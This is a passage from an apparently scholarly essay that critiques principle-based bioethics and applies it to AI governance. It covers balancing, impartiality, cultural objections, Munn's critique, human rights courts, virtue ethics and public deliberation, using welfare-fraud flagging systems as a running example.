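Beauchamp and Childress kept balancing as a separate method for conflicts that specification leaves unresolved. In their 1994 edition, they answered the charge that balancing was mere intuition by listing conditions for overriding a norm. Suppose the office wants to search claimants' bank records for mistakes, which would intrude on their privacy. It must have better reasons for acting on the norm that favours the search than on the one that forbids it. The search must have a realistic chance of achieving its purpose, and there must be no morally preferable alternative, such as asking for a payslip. The office must also intrude as little as possible and try to limit any bad effects.

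In *Balancing Principles in Beauchamp and Childress*, Tomlinson argued that only the first condition concerns which norm is weightier, and that it assumes the answer. The other conditions help people find out whether they can avoid the conflict. Beauchamp and Childress used these well to argue against American states' requirement of HIV tests before marriage, because voluntary tests and counselling protected spouses better and intruded less. But they also discussed a patient who did not want to know the result of his HIV test, which was positive. They concluded in one sentence that his doctor was right to tell him, given the possible consequences. That sentence gives someone who puts more weight on the patient's wishes no reason to change their mind.

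People can say what makes a consideration weighty, so Tomlinson went too far in concluding that balancing rests on intuitions for which nobody can give reasons. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* gives the example of parents who refuse, on religious grounds, a safe treatment that would save their child's life. Someone who overrules them can explain that the child would otherwise die and that the treatment is a small burden, and can add that a smaller benefit or a riskier treatment might change the answer. An official could defend the norm about stopped payments in the same way. At some point, though, people have no further reasons to give, and Beauchamp and Childress admitted that "some intuitive and subjective weightings are unavoidable".

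Beauchamp and Childress also had to explain where the principles get their authority. From 1994 they appealed to the common morality, a concept that was absent from the first three editions of their book and that Gert had long used against them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they generally absorbed their critics' ideas, while Gert kept his approach sharply separate. Their appeal is modest because they do not claim that the shared norms form a theory. It gives people a reason to accept that cruelty and dishonesty are wrong, but there is no shared tradition about false flags and calibration.

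Annoni thinks the more serious gap concerns impartiality. Beauchamp and Childress require an impartial standpoint but, he argues, never define one, and they could not do so without at least a minimal moral theory. A doctor who decides how much to tell a patient weighs the reasons alone, so she is effectively a judge in her own case. A profession that writes its own code has the same problem on a larger scale. The objection is stronger against a software company that chooses its own product's fairness measure, since it can calculate beforehand which measure the product will pass.

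Gert and his colleagues had a test of impartiality. People first describe a case using only features that everyone could understand, then ask what would follow if everybody knew that such conduct was allowed. The conduct is justified if all impartial, rational people would accept this, wrong if none would, and controversial if they would disagree. A company that privately picks the most flattering measure would fail this test, because hardly anyone would want all companies to be free to do that.

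However, the test doesn't determine which of the two standards in the table to adopt, because impartial people could want either one to be public policy, depending on how they rank the harms. Gert and his colleagues accepted that some moral disagreements have no single answer, and thought any theory that implied otherwise was false. A unified theory can therefore exclude dishonest solutions without resolving the main disagreement.

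### When agreement is only about words

Mittelstadt applied a similar criticism to lists of AI principles. Fairness and dignity are what philosophers call essentially contested concepts. People can sincerely and reasonably disagree about what these words mean, because the meaning depends on their wider political and moral views. He thought this vagueness at best leaves room to adapt a principle to local conditions, and at worst hides a disagreement that developers then settle by themselves.

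Elizabeth Seger, a researcher in AI governance, defended the principles as a starting point. As Silk (2022) summarises her argument in *High Theory and Ethical AI*, they give developers a common vocabulary for weighing risks and help create a professional culture. She also argued that later rules work better where people already hold the values behind them. Even Gert and his colleagues thought that the Belmont Report's broad wording had allowed a consensus that a more detailed account would have prevented.

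Silk also recalls the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's observation that people can often agree about what to do while disagreeing about the principle behind it. Medical ethics could build on such agreement about cases, but in AI ethics people have mostly agreed on principles and disagreed about cases, which gives an engineer much less to work with.

This suggests starting from cases, a method called casuistry. Almost everyone now agrees that Australia's Robodebt scheme was wrong, so officials could compare each new system with it. But the case does not show which of its features made it wrong. One official might conclude that software should never raise a debt, and another only that claimants should not have to disprove one. Cases make the meaning of a principle clearer but don't remove the need for one because, as Beauchamp argued, casuists always need some principle to connect one case with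 the next. He also argued that classical casuistry declined after 1650 partly because skilled practitioners could justify opposite conclusions.

### Are the principles Western?

The cultural objection concerns the content of the lists as well as who wrote them. Critics argue that the principles assume that a person is a separate individual who has preferences, gives consent and owns data. In the southern African tradition of Ubuntu, people become persons through their relationships with others. Sabelo Mhlambi, a computer scientist, argued in 2020 that this view gives AI governance a better foundation than the ideal of the rational individual. The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane also argued in 2021 for a relational ethics that begins with the people a system is most likely to harm.

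Suppose a lending app asks a borrower for permission to read her contacts. She agrees, and when she misses a payment, the lender phones her relatives and employer to shame her into paying. If autonomy means individual consent, the lender respected her autonomy, since she agreed to share her contacts. Under a relational approach, the wrong is immediately clear, because the lender used her ties to other people as security for a loan and none of those people agreed to that.

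Defenders can reply that the existing principles cover this too. The calls harm the borrower and her relatives, so they breach non-maleficence. Childress and Beauchamp (2021), in *Common Morality Principles in Biomedical Ethics*, answered critics who deny that a common morality exists and think the search for one limits diversity. Their framework distinguishes a small set of universal norms from the many particular moralities that cultures, religions and professions build on them. The official lists are not all individualist, either. The recommendation that UNESCO's 193 member states adopted in 2021 includes the idea that every human being belongs to a greater whole.

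Some differences are too deep for this reply. Childress and Beauchamp cite Chinese scholars who contrast Confucian ideas of duty to one's parents with what they see as Western individualism. A son might ask a hospital's AI assistant for his elderly father's diagnosis before the father has heard it. If respect for autonomy means that the patient controls the information, the assistant should refuse. If serious illness is a matter for the family, refusing may be disrespectful to both father and son. Asking each patient in advance what he prefers is sensible, but it already treats the individual's choice as decisive.

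Relational ethics has its own disagreements. Defenders of Ubuntu disagree about how much room it leaves for individual rights, and a community can value harmony so highly that it silences the people it treats worst. In the benefits office, relational ethics would encourage officials to ask second-language claimants why they struggle with the form, which is probably the most useful first step. But some mistakes would remain after the office translated the form, and it would still have to choose a standard for flagging them.

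### Do principles distract from power?

In his 2022 article "The uselessness of AI ethics", the media scholar Luke Munn argued that AI principles are meaningless because people dispute their content, isolated because the industry and the universities that train its workers mostly ignore ethics, and toothless because breaking them has no consequences. He also thought they were dangerous because they take money and attention away from better approaches. He recommended instead thinking more broadly about systems of oppression and more narrowly about accuracy and audits.

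On this view, the table about flags leaves out most of what matters, including why the office has bought software to find claimants' mistakes but not its own underpayments, and who profits from the contract. A supplier may be glad to discuss two definitions of fairness for months, because the participants take it for granted that the product will go ahead.

The philosopher Björn Lundgren defended ethical guidelines against Munn in 2023. Calling them "useless" is certainly too strong for Europe, where one set of guidelines shaped a law with large fines. Munn's alternatives also depend on principles. An auditor can report that flags are right 80 per cent of the time in one group and 50 per cent in the other, but needs some idea of justice to call this a fault. People who object to oppression also make a moral claim about how the powerful should treat everyone else.

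Munn's argument about wasted effort is empirical and hard to test. Nobody knows whether the people who drafted principles would otherwise have spent their time on audits or legislation, and some did both. His point about power still holds despite the replies, because it concerns who gets to specify the principle. If only suppliers and officials take part, their specification will tend to suit them even if they are all sincere.

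### Would another foundation do better?

Beauchamp himself thought people could resolve some conflicts by turning to a procedure or to somebody with authority, instead of reasoning about the principles involved. Some alternatives to a list of principles are better at settling conflicts in these ways.

In 2020, Karen Yeung, Andrew Howes and Ganna Pogrebna proposed human rights as the basis for AI governance, partly to end ethics washing. Human rights law has courts, which usually apply a test of proportionality when rights conflict with other aims. They ask whether a measure has a legitimate aim, is suitable and necessary, and brings enough benefit to justify the intrusion. This test is close to Beauchamp and Childress's list of conditions, and its last step still requires balancing. But in court, a judge with no stake in the result has to give reasons, and the losing side has to obey.

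In February 2020, a court in The Hague used this kind of reasoning against SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to find people who might be committing fraud. The judges accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the legislation failed to strike a fair balance with the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. Their ruling left the legislation with no binding effect, which no list of principles could have done.

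However, human rights treaties mainly bind states, and apply to companies through national laws. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, leaves each country considerable choice about how to deal with private companies. Equality law would not give a court a formula for the flags either. European law forbids apparently neutral practices that put a protected group at a disadvantage without good justification, but lawyers could describe either pattern of errors as a disadvantage.

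**Virtue ethics** starts with character. Beauchamp imagined a doctor who meets every obligation but detests her patients and cares only about money and avoiding lawsuits. Her character is flawed in a way that no list of duties describes. In 2022 the AI ethicist Thilo Hagendorff proposed that developers cultivate justice, honesty, responsibility and care, because principles alone had changed little. Care ethics adds attention to dependence and need, so a caring official would notice that a claimant is frightened and telephone her before stopping her money.

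Such people are valuable because rules never cover everything, and an honest engineer will report a fault that no auditor thought to look for. But two conscientious officials could disagree about the flags, and appealing to virtue or care does not settle which of them is right. As Beauchamp noted, people also tend to judge those close to them more favourably, so they need impartial norms to correct their sympathies. A claimant cannot sue an office for lacking compassion, and character is a poor basis for institutional rules and for dealings between strangers.

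**Public deliberation** offers a procedure for choosing principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The organisers trained a model on the statements that won broad support. They left out those that divided people, including one about prioritising marginalised communities and another about putting individual liberty before collective welfare. The exercise found common ground but set aside the hardest disagreements about justice.

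Deliberation can also lead to binding rules if a government acts on it. In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry brought together about 450 citizens online to discuss fraudulent advertisements, many of which used deepfakes of famous people. That summer, parliament passed a law requiring platforms to verify their advertisers' identities. The citizens were not suppliers judging their own products, so the process addressed part of Annoni's worry about impartiality.

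A procedure does not guarantee a just result. Annoni points out that in a purely procedural ethics, nothing would prevent a community from adopting entirely different principles. If the benefits office asked a representative panel to choose between equal suspicion and equally meaningful flags, first-language speakers would usually be in the majority, and many would benefit from the standard that wrongly flagged fewer of them. The panel could settle a question that philosophers have left open, but second-language claimants would still need rights that the panel could not vote away and a court willing to enforce them.
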